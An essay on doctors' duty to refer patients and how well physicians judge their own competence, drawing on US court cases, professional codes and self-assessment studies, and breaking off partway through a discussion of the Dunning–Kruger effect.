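# How well doctors judge their own competence, and what that means for the duty to refer

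## Why a doctor's duty to refer depends on the doctor's own judgement

The duty to refer requires a doctor to bring in a better qualified practitioner, or send the patient to one, when the patient needs care that the doctor cannot competently give. Regulators and professional bodies write the duty into their codes, and courts enforce a version of it through negligence law. It matters most in general practice, where patients arrive with undiagnosed illnesses, but it also binds specialists. The doctor who owes the duty usually also decides whether it applies.

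*King v. Flamm*, a 1969 decision of the Supreme Court of Texas, describes a fairly clear example. In October 1966 Mary Louise King went home from hospital in Amarillo after an operation on her spine. About three weeks later she woke with a pain in the left side of her chest. Her general practitioner was Kenneth Flamm, and an associate of his diagnosed pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs, and gave her an antibiotic. On November 11 she coughed up a large clot of blood and called Flamm, who told her that it was not coming from her lungs and that she had nothing to worry about. On November 20, feverish and in extreme pain, she phoned Tom Duke, a specialist in internal medicine, and asked him to see her. When Duke learned that she was Flamm's patient, he told her she would have to call Flamm. Flamm put her in hospital, where she asked him to bring in Duke in case something had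 been missed. Flamm had looked at the X-rays, was satisfied that she had pneumonia, and did not think pneumonia called for a consultant.

She kept coughing up blood, with some better spells, for another six weeks. When she returned to hospital on January 5, Flamm recorded the cause of her symptoms as undetermined and this time agreed to her request. Duke saw her the next day and promptly diagnosed pulmonary embolism, meaning that clots from the veins of her legs and pelvis had lodged in her lungs. She later had surgery to keep more clots from travelling upward.

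Flamm seems to have had no doubts during those weeks. Pneumonia fitted much of what he saw, and the clots were dark, whereas he and Duke both associated embolism with bright red blood. Others did warn him. The patient asked for a specialist in November, and on December 4 the radiologist reported that the shadows on her lungs "could be secondary to emboli". But getting a specialist to the bedside depended on Flamm.

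An American medical licence does not stop a general practitioner from treating such a patient alone. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, state boards issue undifferentiated licences, which are not tied to a specialty and do not require a specialty certificate. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Medical board opinion on practice drift* (2023) adopts a statement by the federation on doctors who move into fields outside their training. Under that statement, a licence confers the privilege of practising "the full breadth of medicine", and physicians are responsible for making sure they are competent in whatever part of it they choose. *When Physicians ‘Drift’ into New Practice, is it Good for Patients?*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, points out that no doctor today can practise every discipline, yet the licence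 does not confine its holder even to medicine or to surgery.

Some limits come from outside. Hospitals grant surgeons and others "privileges" to perform particular procedures, and the New Mexico board wants hospital administrators to check, when they reappoint a doctor, that the doctor has trained for the procedures on the list. It also suggests that state boards could look through billing records for signs of drift. Because these checks apply to kinds of work, they would catch a family doctor who had taken up liposuction, but they can't show whether one woman's cough is beyond a family doctor's ability.

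The profession has reasons for not wanting stricter rules about when to refer. Fields overlap, and doctors with the same certificate differ in what they can do. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care*, calls mandatory referral "discriminatory" when it is based on specialty or department and ignores what the individual doctor can do. That position is reasonable, but it means someone must judge the doctor's capability for each patient, and the person available to do so is usually the doctor in question.

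### What the professional codes require

The General Medical Council, Britain's medical regulator, phrases its standards as commands. Paragraph 2 of its *Good medical practice* (2024) reads: "You must recognise and work within the limits of your competence." It adds that doctors may practise only under a level of supervision that suits their role, training and task. Paragraph 7 requires doctors providing care to consult colleagues or a supervising clinician "where appropriate", and to refer the patient to another suitably qualified practitioner "when this serves their needs".

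The word "recognise" in paragraph 2 is important. A doctor can obey an order to stay within known limits by trying harder, but a doctor who fails to recognise their limits will generally not know that they have failed.

The General Medical Council's more detailed guidance, *Delegation and referral*, still requires doctors to use their professional judgement in applying the standards. It defines referral as arranging for another professional or service to take over part or all of a patient's care. Doctors who have accepted a task from a colleague must seek help if they "become concerned" that they may not be able to do it safely. They must also be competent to do the task, so an incompetent doctor who isn't concerned has still broken the rules, but the instruction to get help applies only once the doctor is concerned. The guidance briefly mentions organisations' own protocols for escalation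 and senior review, which may well trigger a review even when nobody is concerned, but it leaves the content of those protocols to the organisations.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the national doctors' body, publishes a code of numbered opinions. These are weaker than the British standards, because the AMA's *Opinions on Patient-Physician Relationships* opens with a notice that the opinions are ethics guidance and do not set rules of law or standards of clinical practice. Under Opinion 1.2.3, *Consultation, Referral & Second Opinions*, physicians should base a decision to consult or refer on the patient's medical needs, choose only people with the right knowledge, skills and licence, and explain the reasons to the patient. Patients remain free to seek a second opinion.

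In Opinion 8.13, the American Medical Association treats competence as "fluid and dependent on context" and as more than knowledge and skill. Its ethics council explained the reasoning in 2019. Under the opinion, physicians at every stage of their careers need to recognise when they can and cannot care properly for "the patient in front of them" and for their patients as a whole. To do so, they should strive for continuous self-awareness, use well-designed self-assessment tools, seek feedback from peers, and watch for circumstances that might impair their work.

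Both codes base referral on the patient's needs, not on whether the doctor feels doubt. As written, a confident doctor who doesn't refer a patient who needs a specialist has failed in this duty just as a doubtful one has. But neither Opinion 1.2.3 nor paragraph 7 specifies a test result, time limit or second reader that would start a consultation by itself, so the treating doctor has to judge the patient's needs using the same knowledge whose adequacy is in question.

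### How courts judge a failure to refer

Courts have long seen that if doctors had to refer only when they actually had doubts, the duty would excuse the doctors who most need it. In *King v. Flamm*, a Texas court held that a general practitioner must consult or refer when he "knows, or in the exercise of reasonable care should know" that the case needs a specialist. New Mexico juries are given the same test in the state Supreme Court's *Duty to inform patient of need for another doctor* (1987), under which a treating doctor who "knows, or should know" that proper treatment requires a doctor with other qualifications must tell the patient.

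In this formula, "knows" covers the doctor who realised that the case was too hard and carried on anyway, while "should know" covers the doctor who never realised but would have done with ordinary care. The New York Court of Appeals used an older version in *Benson v. Dean* (1921), a case about a patient left in agony after an operation in which a needle had broken. It asked whether a general practitioner "has reason to doubt, and under the circumstances should doubt" his own skill. A doctor can have reason to doubt his skill without doubting it, so even this wording is mostly about the evidence in front of him, though it sounds like a question about his state of mind.

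To decide what a doctor should have known, courts look to other doctors. The general instruction in New Mexico, the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Duty of doctor or other health care provider* (2025), sets the standard at the knowledge, skill and care that reasonably well-qualified doctors ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Jurors normally have to take that standard from expert witnesses and may not rely on their own knowledge. The comparison can produce surprising results. In Mrs King's case Duke and a surgeon, Patrick Oles, both stated that Flamm's diagnosis was reasonable for a general practitioner. Oles also testified that while she was in hospital and in such trouble "most general practitioners would have and should have called in a specialist". A doctor can thus make an excusable mistake about the illness and still be at fault for making it alone. (The court did not find that Flamm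 was negligent. It held only that the lower courts had been wrong to end the case without a trial.)

Under the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Larsen v. Yelle* (1976), failing to refer does not by itself make a general practitioner liable. Irl Larsen fell from a stool and splintered his wrist. His general practitioner, Matthew Yelle, set it in an ordinary circular plaster cast, the arm swelled, the cast had to come apart, and the bone healed out of shape. An orthopaedic specialist testified that general practitioners customarily refer such fractures, and that orthopaedic surgeons do not put circular casts on them at the outset because they expect severe swelling. The court ordered a new trial and explained that a general practitioner who treats when he should refer must meet the specialist's standard. The patient must also show that the treatment was worse than a specialist's would have been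 and that the difference caused the injury. A doctor who exceeds his competence but happens to choose the right treatment is therefore not liable, and he does not learn from the law that he should have referred.

Doctors need not defer to better colleagues as much as the ethical codes might suggest. *Of Competence and Referrals* (Stein, 2015) describes *St. John v. Peterson* (2015), in which a South Dakota patient sued over the repair of a vesicovaginal fistula, an abnormal opening between the bladder and the vagina. She argued that her doctor, who did not specialise in such repairs, should have sent her to someone who did. The trial judge told the jury that a physician must refer, or recommend a specialist's help, if "a reasonably careful and skillful physician" would do so in the circumstances. The jury found for the doctor, and the state's supreme court upheld the verdict. The patient's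 expert had criticised the doctor for not disclosing that fistulas were outside the doctor's specialty, but had never said whether a reasonably careful physician would have referred the patient. The court also upheld the exclusion of evidence about the doctor's other fistula patients, because it did not show incompetence.

On Stein's reading, a duty to refer arises when the doctor is not competent to perform the procedure, or when the doctor's peers customarily refer such patients. The availability of a more experienced or more successful doctor does not create a duty, even if a cost-benefit analysis would favour referral. Stein approves of this approach because courts cannot write and update medical rules, so they leave the task to the profession, and because doctors who follow the profession's customs can work without fear of being sued.

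*The Physician's Duty to Refer to a Specialist* (1994), an article on Colorado law, expects a much broader duty, one that also arises when it becomes reasonably apparent that a patient would be likely to benefit from a specialist. The Minnesota judges in Larsen's case remarked that testimony about "custom and practice" was less helpful than testimony in the terms of the legal standard itself, which counts against Stein's view that custom is the standard. The decisions share an objective test, under which a doctor's sincere belief that the case was within their competence is no defence if a reasonable colleague would have recognised that it was not.

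Courts apply the objective standard after the treatment, sometimes years later. Mrs King fell ill in November 1966, and in June 1969 the Texas court was still deciding whether she could have a trial. Larsen broke his wrist in April 1972 and won his new trial in October 1976. The threat of liability must sometimes influence doctors in advance. If general practitioners customarily refer splintered wrists, a doctor who knows the custom only has to recognise the fracture, not judge his own skill. Such a custom helps less when the doctor has the wrong illness in mind, since a doctor who mistakes an embolism for pneumonia won't know that a custom of referring embolisms applies. Oles's testimony suggests there may also be a custom of referring patients who keep failing to get better, which a doctor could follow even if he was wrong about the cause. Without some such rule, the objective standard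 affects treatment only through the doctor's own guess about what a reasonable colleague would do.

### The four steps of a referral

A referral that starts with the doctor happens only if four things go right. The doctor must have a fair idea of their own general competence and notice, while treating a particular patient, that the case exceeds it. They must then decide that their doubt is large enough to justify a referral, and ask for help.

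The court cases show that a doctor can know the limits of his general competence without noticing that a particular patient needs care beyond them. Yelle understood his general competence quite well. He testified that he would have needed two weeks of special training to treat a fracture with pins, the method specialists usually chose. But a jury could have found that he failed to notice that Larsen's wrist needed specialist treatment. The need to refer is easy to notice when the doctor plainly can't provide what the patient needs, as in the LSU Law Center's example of an internist who cannot perform endoscopy and whose patient is bleeding from the gut. It was harder to notice for Flamm, who had an antibiotic for the disease he believed he was treating.

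The law has no agreed answer to how much doubt should lead a doctor to refer. The Texas judges accepted that a general practitioner need not consult a specialist "on every conceivable complication", so the referral threshold, the level of doubt or risk at which a doctor refers instead of carrying on, is above zero. The Colorado article describes a failure to act in *Jones v. Vroom* (1896), in which a woman being treated for typhoid developed a pain in her eye and asked one of her doctors for an eye specialist. He promised to arrange it but did not. She lost the sight of that eye, and her suit failed because she had engaged him only for the typhoid.

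A limit on what an agent may do is self-enforced if it depends on these steps, because it takes effect only when the agent itself judges that it has been reached. The duty to refer is mostly self-enforced. An instruction to an AI system to hand difficult cases to a human is also self-enforced if the system has to decide which cases are difficult. A hospital's refusal to let a paediatrician operate is not, because it applies whatever the paediatrician thinks.

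### Knowing oneself in general and in the particular case

Knowing one's competence and noticing a hard case take different abilities, though people often call both "knowing your limits". Self-assessment is a person's general rating of their own knowledge or skill, such as a family doctor's opinion that he is good at skin disease. Researchers check self-assessments against tests, observation, chart audits or ratings by others. Self-monitoring is noticing, while working on a particular case or question, whether one is likely to get it right. Doctors need both to follow the American Medical Association's sentence about the patient in front of them and the patients in their practice as a whole.

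Studies find that doctors' self-assessments match outside measures only weakly, but this does not settle how well doctors monitor themselves in each case. A doctor who overrates his skill in dermatology may still rightly hesitate over a particular rash, and a modest doctor may feel sure when he should have doubts.

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how well someone's confidence reflects their accuracy. Calibration is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated doctor makes 100 diagnoses with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Someone can have either without the other. Suppose two doctors see the same ten patients, and each gets the first seven diagnoses right and the last three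 wrong.

| | Doctor A's confidence | Doctor B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 to 7 (diagnosis right) | 70% in each | 95% in each |
| Cases 8 to 10 (diagnosis wrong) | 70% in each | 85% in each |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Share of diagnoses right | 70% | 70% |

Doctor A is perfectly calibrated. She is 70% confident in every diagnosis, and 70% of her diagnoses are right. But her confidence is useless for choosing whom to refer, because it is the same for the patients she has misdiagnosed as for the others. Doctor B is badly calibrated. He is overconfident, meaning that his average confidence exceeds his accuracy, in his case by 22 percentage points. He is 85% confident in three diagnoses that are all wrong. But he is always less confident when he is wrong than when he is right.

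A common way to score discrimination is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Doctor B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 21 pairs and scores 1. Doctor A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair and scores 0.5, the score expected by chance.

If both doctors must refer any patient whose diagnosis they are less than 90% confident in, Doctor B refers exactly the three patients he has misdiagnosed, while Doctor A refers all ten, seven of them needlessly. If the threshold is 80% instead, Doctor A still refers everyone and Doctor B refers no one, so Doctor B's overconfidence does harm when the threshold doesn't allow for it. A supervisor who knew Doctor B's habits could fix this by raising the threshold, but no threshold would help Doctor A, who can only refer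 everyone or no one. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for referral.

The example is simplified in one respect, as Larsen's case shows. A wrong diagnosis is a reason to refer only if someone else would probably do better, and a doctor who diagnoses correctly may still need to refer because the treatment is beyond their skill. The doctor therefore needs to be able to tell which patients would do better with someone else. This is harder than judging whether a diagnosis is right, because it requires some idea of what the specialist knows.

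## How well doctors' ratings of their competence match outside measures

Researchers test the first of the four steps, having a fair idea of one's general competence, by asking doctors to rate their ability at something and then measuring it. In 2006 Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues collected such comparisons in a systematic review for the medical journal *JAMA*, *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*. Their main concern was continuing education, because American doctors largely choose their own courses and will choose badly if they don't know where they are weak.

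Davis and colleagues searched five databases, including MEDLINE back to 1966, and had 725 articles left after removing duplicates and plainly irrelevant titles. They included only studies that compared doctors' ratings of their own knowledge, skill or performance with an outside measure that other researchers could repeat. At least half of the participants had to be practising physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) or similar professionals such as nurse practitioners. The studies also had to come from Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia or New Zealand, which train doctors in similar ways. Davis and colleagues excluded studies of medical students, and they accepted a study of a training course only if it had figures from before the course.

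Seventeen studies met these conditions. Three of them used two outside measures each, which made 20 comparisons. Self-assessment had little, no, or an inverse relation to the outside measure in 13 comparisons, and a positive relation in the other seven.

Davis and colleagues did not combine the results into one estimate because the studies measured such different things. Some doctors predicted their score on an upcoming test, others assessed their past work, and others listed what they still needed to learn. The outside measures included written examinations, actors playing patients, chart audits, supervisors' opinions and patients' satisfaction.

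The count of 13 against 7 is a rough indication that the relation is weak, but it doesn't measure how weak. It gives a study of 12 residents the same weight as a study of 414 physicians, and it depends on what the reviewers counted as positive. One of the seven positive comparisons rests on correlations between 0.29 and 0.50, while one of the other 13 found correlations of up to 0.3. (A correlation, written r, is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises.) Small studies can also miss a real relation. One of the 17 studies had 22 newly qualified British doctors, and with so few people a correlation must exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

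The studies were also of mixed quality. Only one reported that the outside observer did not know how the doctors had rated themselves. Nine gave no useful description of the people who declined to take part, and eight included only trainees.

### The studies behind the count

Tracey, Arroll and colleagues (1997), in *The validity of general practitioners' self assessment of knowledge*, came closest to asking the question a referring doctor needs answered. They drew 100 general practitioners at random from a list in Auckland and asked them to rate their knowledge of 20 common problems on a nine-point scale. Three months later, 67 of them took a 50-item true-false test on thyroid disorders, which a panel of working general practitioners had checked for relevance. The average score was 34, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. Self-ratings correlated with scores at 0.19 on this test and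 0.21 on a second test about diabetes.

The delay might have obscured the relation, as might having doctors take both tests by post and not quite anonymously. Tracey and colleagues therefore ran a third test, on sexually transmitted diseases, with 60 doctors who rated themselves and took the test anonymously at the start of a course. The correlation was again 0.19. None of the three results is statistically significant alone, and the margin of error for the thyroid test runs from −0.05 to 0.42. But because the three results are similar, a weak relation seems more likely than none.

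A much larger study, by Parker and colleagues, had similar results. According to Davis and colleagues, 311 American family medicine residents predicted their scores on an examination they were about to take. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was no higher than 0.3 in any part of the examination. The lowest-scoring quarter of residents made especially poor predictions, a pattern that researchers have studied in its own right.

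In *Impact of educational intervention on confidence and competence*, Leopold, Morgan and colleagues (2005) tested 93 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at a knee-injection course. Before any teaching, the practitioners stated their confidence and injected a model knee whose sensors detected whether the needle was in the right place. The more confident practitioners tended to do worse (correlation −0.25). They then learned from a printed manual, a video or hands-on teaching. All three groups improved by about the same amount, and the correlation rose to 0.24. Even then, confidence correlated far more strongly with the practitioners' own opinion of how the injection had gone (0.72) than with the sensor results.

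These practitioners had all signed up for a course in the procedure, which makes them an unusual sample, so their results don't show that confident doctors are generally worse. A smaller study of an office procedure, *Does general experience affect self-assessment?* (2018), found weak positive correlations before training, 0.25 among 18 experienced family doctors and 0.15 among 19 first-year residents, neither significant. After a workshop, the correlation for the experienced doctors was 0.60, though with so few people the rise could be due to chance.

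Two of the positive results concern narrow specialist tasks. Paradise and colleagues asked 414 American paediatricians and gynaecologists to judge case histories and photographs of possible child sexual abuse. Those who called themselves skilled agreed with an expert panel on four of seven descriptions of the physical findings and on all seven interpretations. The rest agreed on two descriptions and five interpretations. Woods and colleagues asked 178 primary care and emergency physicians how comfortable they felt diagnosing smallpox, then showed them cases and photographs. The more comfortable doctors had about twice the odds of scoring well.

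Perhaps these doctors had an easier question to answer. A paediatrician who says she is experienced in examining abused children is partly describing her past work. Smallpox disappeared in the 1970s, so most doctors will know whether they have ever studied the rash. But a narrow task does not guarantee accurate self-assessment. Injecting a knee is a narrow task too, and Eva, Cunnington and colleagues (2004), in *How Can I Know What I Don't Know?*, found poor self-assessment even in a well-defined field. Even among the self-described experts on abuse, up to 20% disagreed with the panel on some findings.

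Another of the seven positive results is probably misclassified. In *Physician Characteristics and the Recognition of Depression and Anxiety in Primary-Care*, Robbins (1994) studied 55 physicians and 600 of their patients, and asked the physicians how sensitive they were to hidden emotions. Davis and colleagues count the study as positive because self-rated sensitivity was associated with diagnosing psychological problems, but they also report that physicians who rated themselves higher were significantly less accurate in their diagnoses. Both could be true if doctors who consider themselves sensitive diagnose distress more often whether or not the patient has it. Because the review was about how accurately doctors assess their competence, the study belongs with the inverse results, which leaves 6 positive results and 14 others.

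Earlier reviews found a similar range. Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002) summarise two of them in *Measuring Self-assessment*. In 1991, Gordon reviewed 18 studies of training in the health professions and found correlations between 0.02 and 0.65 for factual knowledge. For general ratings of performance over a long period, the highest correlation in six studies was 0.32. In 1989, Falchikov and Boud pooled studies of students in many subjects and found an average correlation of 0.39.

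### What a weak correlation means

Few people know intuitively how strong a correlation of 0.2 is. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a way to convert correlations into probabilities. Here, it can be used to calculate how likely it is that, of two doctors picked at random, the one who rates himself higher is also the better doctor.

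Suppose that self-ratings and ability both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and do so jointly. Let u be the difference between the two doctors' self-ratings and v the difference between their abilities, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. These differences have the same correlation r as the original measures, so v can be split into a part that follows u and a part, w, that is independent of it:

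v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·w

On a graph with u on one axis and w on the other, the possible pairs of doctors form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. The chance of landing in any wedge from the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by a full turn, 2π. The pairs with u above zero fill one half of the graph. The pairs with v above zero fill another half, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The two halves overlap in a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(r), and an equal wedge on the opposite side holds the pairs in which both differences are negative. In both wedges the doctor with the higher self-rating is the better one, so adding them and dividing by 2π gives

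probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance that the doctor with the higher self-rating is better |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Leopold and colleagues, before teaching | 42% |
| 0 | No relation | 50% |
| 0.2 | Tracey and colleagues, roughly | 56% |
| 0.32 | Gordon's highest figure for general ratings | 60% |
| 0.39 | Falchikov and Boud's average | 63% |
| 0.65 | Gordon's highest figure for knowledge | 73% |
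| 0.95 | For comparison | 90% |

If self-ratings are as accurate as Tracey and colleagues found, asking two general practitioners which of them knows more about thyroid disease is slightly better than tossing a coin. Even if one doctor rates himself two standard deviations above the other, the chance that he knows more is only 61%.

The same formula applies when doctors compare themselves with the median doctor. At a correlation of 0.2, about 44 of every 100 doctors who place themselves in the upper half on some subject belong in the lower half. Doctors who keep patients because they believe they are better than most at treating the condition would be wrong at about that rate.

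### Doctors who rate themselves too low

A correlation between self-ratings and outside measures shows roughly how well the ratings distinguish more competent doctors from less competent ones (discrimination), but not whether doctors rate themselves too high or too low (calibration). If all doctors overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation could still be perfect.

Doctors who misjudge their competence do sometimes seem to overrate it, as people tend to assume. Davis and colleagues describe a study by Barnsley and colleagues of 30 Australian doctors in their first year after graduation, whose confidence exceeded their observed performance in all seven of the procedures tested. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers compared ratings on a four-point confidence scale with percentage scores on a practical examination, and nobody knows what percentage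 a rating of 3 out of 4 corresponds to.

In the largest of these studies, doctors instead underrated themselves. Narayanan, Farmer and Greco (2018), in *Multisource feedback as part of the Medical Board of Australia’s Professional Performance*, had 1,888 doctors rate themselves on the same questionnaire their colleagues used to rate them. Its 18 items ranged from clinical knowledge to punctuality, each rated from "poor" (scored as 20%) to "excellent" (100%). The doctors gave themselves 76% on average, and their colleagues gave them 88%. On another questionnaire, designed for patients, 375 doctors gave themselves 78%, and their patients gave them 88%.

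The doctors' average self-ratings did not correlate with their colleagues' average ratings of them, although the sample of 1,888 people was large enough to detect a correlation of even 0.05. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings had a weak positive relation on ten of the 18 items, but not on clinical knowledge, clinical ability or "awareness of limitations". The correlation between the doctors' self-ratings and their patients' ratings was only 0.13.

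The outside scores had some value, even though the doctors had chosen which colleagues to ask and nearly everyone did well. Colleagues' and patients' scores correlated at 0.31, so two groups who saw different sides of a doctor's work agreed to some extent about which doctors were good. The doctors' two ratings of themselves, one on each questionnaire, correlated at 0.88. As with the knee injections, these doctors seem to have had a settled opinion of themselves that depended little on what an outsider could see.

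It is harder to say whether they were really underconfident. Some may have rated themselves modestly, and colleagues whom a doctor has picked are likely to give generous ratings. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, point out that vague scales cannot show over- or underconfidence, because nobody has defined what a person who is "somewhat confident" is claiming. "Good" and "very good" are just as undefined. Most of the doctors were also registrars, the Australian term for doctors in specialist training, who may be humbler than their seniors. Of the four groups, the 285 doctors whom the regulator had required to take part rated themselves highest and got the lowest scores from colleagues.

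Still, the Australian figures are a good reason to distinguish inaccuracy from overconfidence. Tracey and colleagues also had participants who thought their knowledge was poor but scored well. Such doctors would tend to refer patients they could have treated, which takes up the patient's time and a specialist's appointment, but a study of missed referrals would not identify these doctors.

### What later reviews add

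Reviews since 2020 have mostly confirmed that doctors' self-ratings are only weakly related to outside measures, though there is some disagreement about who rates themselves more accurately. *Self-Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2020) covers 40 studies in which 1,753 people performed surgical tasks. Older and more experienced participants rated themselves more accurately, as did those who watched a video of themselves, while participants under stress were less accurate. Those who misjudged their skill tended to overestimate it. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, had found poor accuracy regardless of level of training.

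Some interventions probably make doctors' general self-assessments more accurate, although Johnson, Durning and colleagues state in *A scoping review of self-monitoring in graduate medical education* that such assessments have repeatedly proved inaccurate "regardless of any intervention". In Leopold's study, practitioners' self-ratings were inversely related to their measured performance before a short lesson and had a weak positive relation to it afterwards. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* concludes that watching recordings of good and bad performances may help, especially people new to a skill. The video studies analysed accuracy in too many different ways for a meta-analysis, which is much the same reason Davis and colleagues had given for not doing one seventeen years earlier.

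Many researchers still use self-assessment as if it were a test of competence. In *Self-assessment*, Yates, Gough and Brazil found that 207 of 1,151 articles on medical education from 2011 to 2021 ignored its known limits. In 63 of those, the only evidence that a course had worked was that participants said they had improved.

Fraundorf and colleagues interpret the same literature more favorably. In their view, doctors' self-assessments do predict performance, "but only weakly to moderately", and how useful they are depends on the purpose. A weak guide is better than none for choosing a course, but it is much less reassuring when a doctor is deciding alone whether they can safely treat a patient.

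### How much of the mismatch comes from the measuring

Four years before Davis and colleagues published their review, Ward and colleagues argued that the standard method, which correlates self-ratings with an expert's ratings across a group, might make people look worse at self-assessment than they are. They reviewed the methods of 67 studies from the health professions and higher education, most of which used this method, and found three problems with it.

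Experts' ratings may be a poor measure of doctors' competence. When supervisors rated orthopaedic residents at the end of a long rotation, the agreement between supervisors was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect. With ratings this unreliable, even residents who judged themselves perfectly would seem to disagree with their supervisors. Their self-ratings could be expected to correlate with a supervisor's ratings at no more than 0.52, the square root of the 0.27 reliability.

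Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation they observe by that same square root. In one study that Ward and colleagues describe, the correction raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.58. Tracey and colleagues mention an earlier study of general practitioners' technical skills, by Jansen and colleagues, in which it raised correlations of about 0.3 to nearly 0.5. The reliabilities of Tracey's own tests ran from 0.47 to 0.67, so the same calculation would raise their correlations from about 0.2 to between 0.23 and 0.28. For two doctors picked at random, the correction raises the chance that the higher self-rater is better from 56% to at most 59% in Tracey's study, and from 60% to 66% in Jansen's. Even the corrected figures leave a great deal of error. Researchers should not also correct for noise in the doctors' own ratings, because a doctor deciding whether to refer has to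 rely on his opinion of himself, noise included.

Outside ratings can also err in the doctor's favour. In *An assessment of the simulated performance of basic clinical procedures*, new doctors rated themselves on nine procedures while observers rated them and ticked off each step done correctly. Seven months into the job, the doctors' self-ratings correlated with the observers' ratings at 0.42 but with the share of correct steps at −0.11. The observers' ratings correlated with the share of correct steps at only 0.22. Doctors and observers therefore agreed more with each other than with the checklist, perhaps because both were impressed by how smoothly the procedure went. Two studies in the 2006 review found a similar pattern. Residents assessing a patient for dementia agreed with their supervisors on six of seven general ratings but on none of 17 specific actions, and the 22 new British doctors'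 self-ratings agreed with their supervisors' ratings but not with their results on a practical examination. Some of the positive correlations may therefore reflect shared impressions, or feedback the supervisor had already given, rather than much insight.

The second objection is that people use rating scales differently. Ward and colleagues imagine four students who each give themselves 5 out of 7, while an expert gives them 7, 5, 3 and 1. The self-ratings cannot correlate with the expert's because they are all the same. But suppose each student also rates the other three, and the best student gives the others 4, 3 and 2 while the worst gives them 6.5, 6 and 5.5. Then all four students know their rank, and they differ only in how generously they mark.

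Doctors surely differ in how they use rating scales, and this would lower correlations in studies like the Australian one. But correcting for it did not improve the match between residents and experts in a study that Ward and colleagues describe. Family medicine residents rated their own interview with an actor playing a patient, then rated four recorded interviews of varying quality, which the researchers used to put everyone's ratings on a common scale. Ward and colleagues also cite several studies in which people judged their peers more accurately than themselves. Peers use the same scales, and their ratings are compared with the same unreliable expert ratings, so if peers do better, something must be wrong with the self-ratings in particular.

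The third objection is that a weak correlation across a group is compatible with most doctors judging themselves accurately. In another of Ward's invented examples, 100 of 120 people assess themselves perfectly, ten good performers badly underrate themselves, and ten poor performers badly overrate themselves. The correlation for the whole group is 0.24, about what real studies find. Ward and colleagues admit that they made the example extreme, and nothing in Tracey's or Parker's results indicates that real doctors divide so neatly. Even if they did, this would not reassure patients much, because the ten who overrate themselves are the ones who fail to refer, and neither they nor anyone who relies on their word can tell that they are overrating themselves.

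To avoid this problem, Ward and colleagues suggest studying each person separately, by asking which of their own skills are strongest and weakest. This removes the effect of some people rating themselves more generously than others, and it suits a general practitioner who must decide which kinds of patient to treat and which to refer. But they concede that a ranking of one's own skills doesn't show whether even the best of them is good enough for safe practice.

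In *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026) asked 30 specialist surgeons, with a median of 20 years' experience, to insert the electrode of a hearing implant into two artificial ears. Sensors recorded force, pressure and movement, so the outside measure did not depend on a human rater. After each insertion, the surgeon rated how gentle it had been. Across the group, these ratings were unrelated to the measurements (correlation −0.08). Surgeons also could not tell which of their own two insertions had been gentler (0.07), even when they had rated one at least three points higher out of ten. Differences in how generously surgeons rate themselves cannot explain this second result, because it compares ratings from the same surgeon.

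The result is limited as evidence about self-knowledge, because a rating given straight after a task is closer to self-monitoring than to a general opinion of one's skill. Many of the forces were also too small for the surgeons to feel without instruments. But doctors often lack information about how their work went. A general practitioner often doesn't learn what became of a patient who went elsewhere, and Tracey and colleagues suggest that general practitioners misjudge their knowledge partly because they work alone and have few chances to discuss cases with peers.

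These correlations may also understate how well doctors know their limits, because nearly all the studies compare people with similar training, and correlations shrink when everyone in a sample is much alike. A family doctor who misjudges how his knowledge of thyroid disease compares with other family doctors' still knows that he can't remove a thyroid. Correlations of 0.2 don't show that doctors are unaware of such large limits, and many referrals, though not Mrs King's, only require a doctor to recognise limits of that size.

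## Whether the weakest doctors overrate themselves most

A duty to refer matters most for the doctors least able to manage a case. Davis and colleagues concluded that the weakest doctors judge themselves less accurately than the rest, partly from the results of Parker's lowest-scoring residents. A weak correlation across a whole group doesn't show this. Psychologists call the pattern of the least able judging themselves least accurately the Dunning–Kruger effect. Lord (2025) warns future doctors about it in *The Dunning-Kruger trap for medical students*, on behalf of the MDU, which helps British doctors facing disciplinary investigations. But researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much of the effect is psychological and how much is a statistical artifact.

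### The same knowledge for doing and for judging

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" because they make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to spot them. For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong with the sentence. Flamm's mistake about Mrs King's lungs may have been of this kind.

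"Unskilled and Unaware of It", a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, tested whether the least skilled people overrate themselves most. It reports four studies of Cornell undergraduates, one on judging jokes, one on grammar and two on logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. In the first logic study, the bottom quarter answered an average of 9.6 out of 20 questions correctly but thought they had answered 14.2 correctly. The top quarter averaged 16.9 and thought they had scored 14.0.

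Kruger and Dunning also invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar students back to mark five other students' tests. The top quarter's marks correlated with the real scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom quarter's at 0.37. After seeing the other tests, the top quarter, who had ranked themselves too low, raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs.

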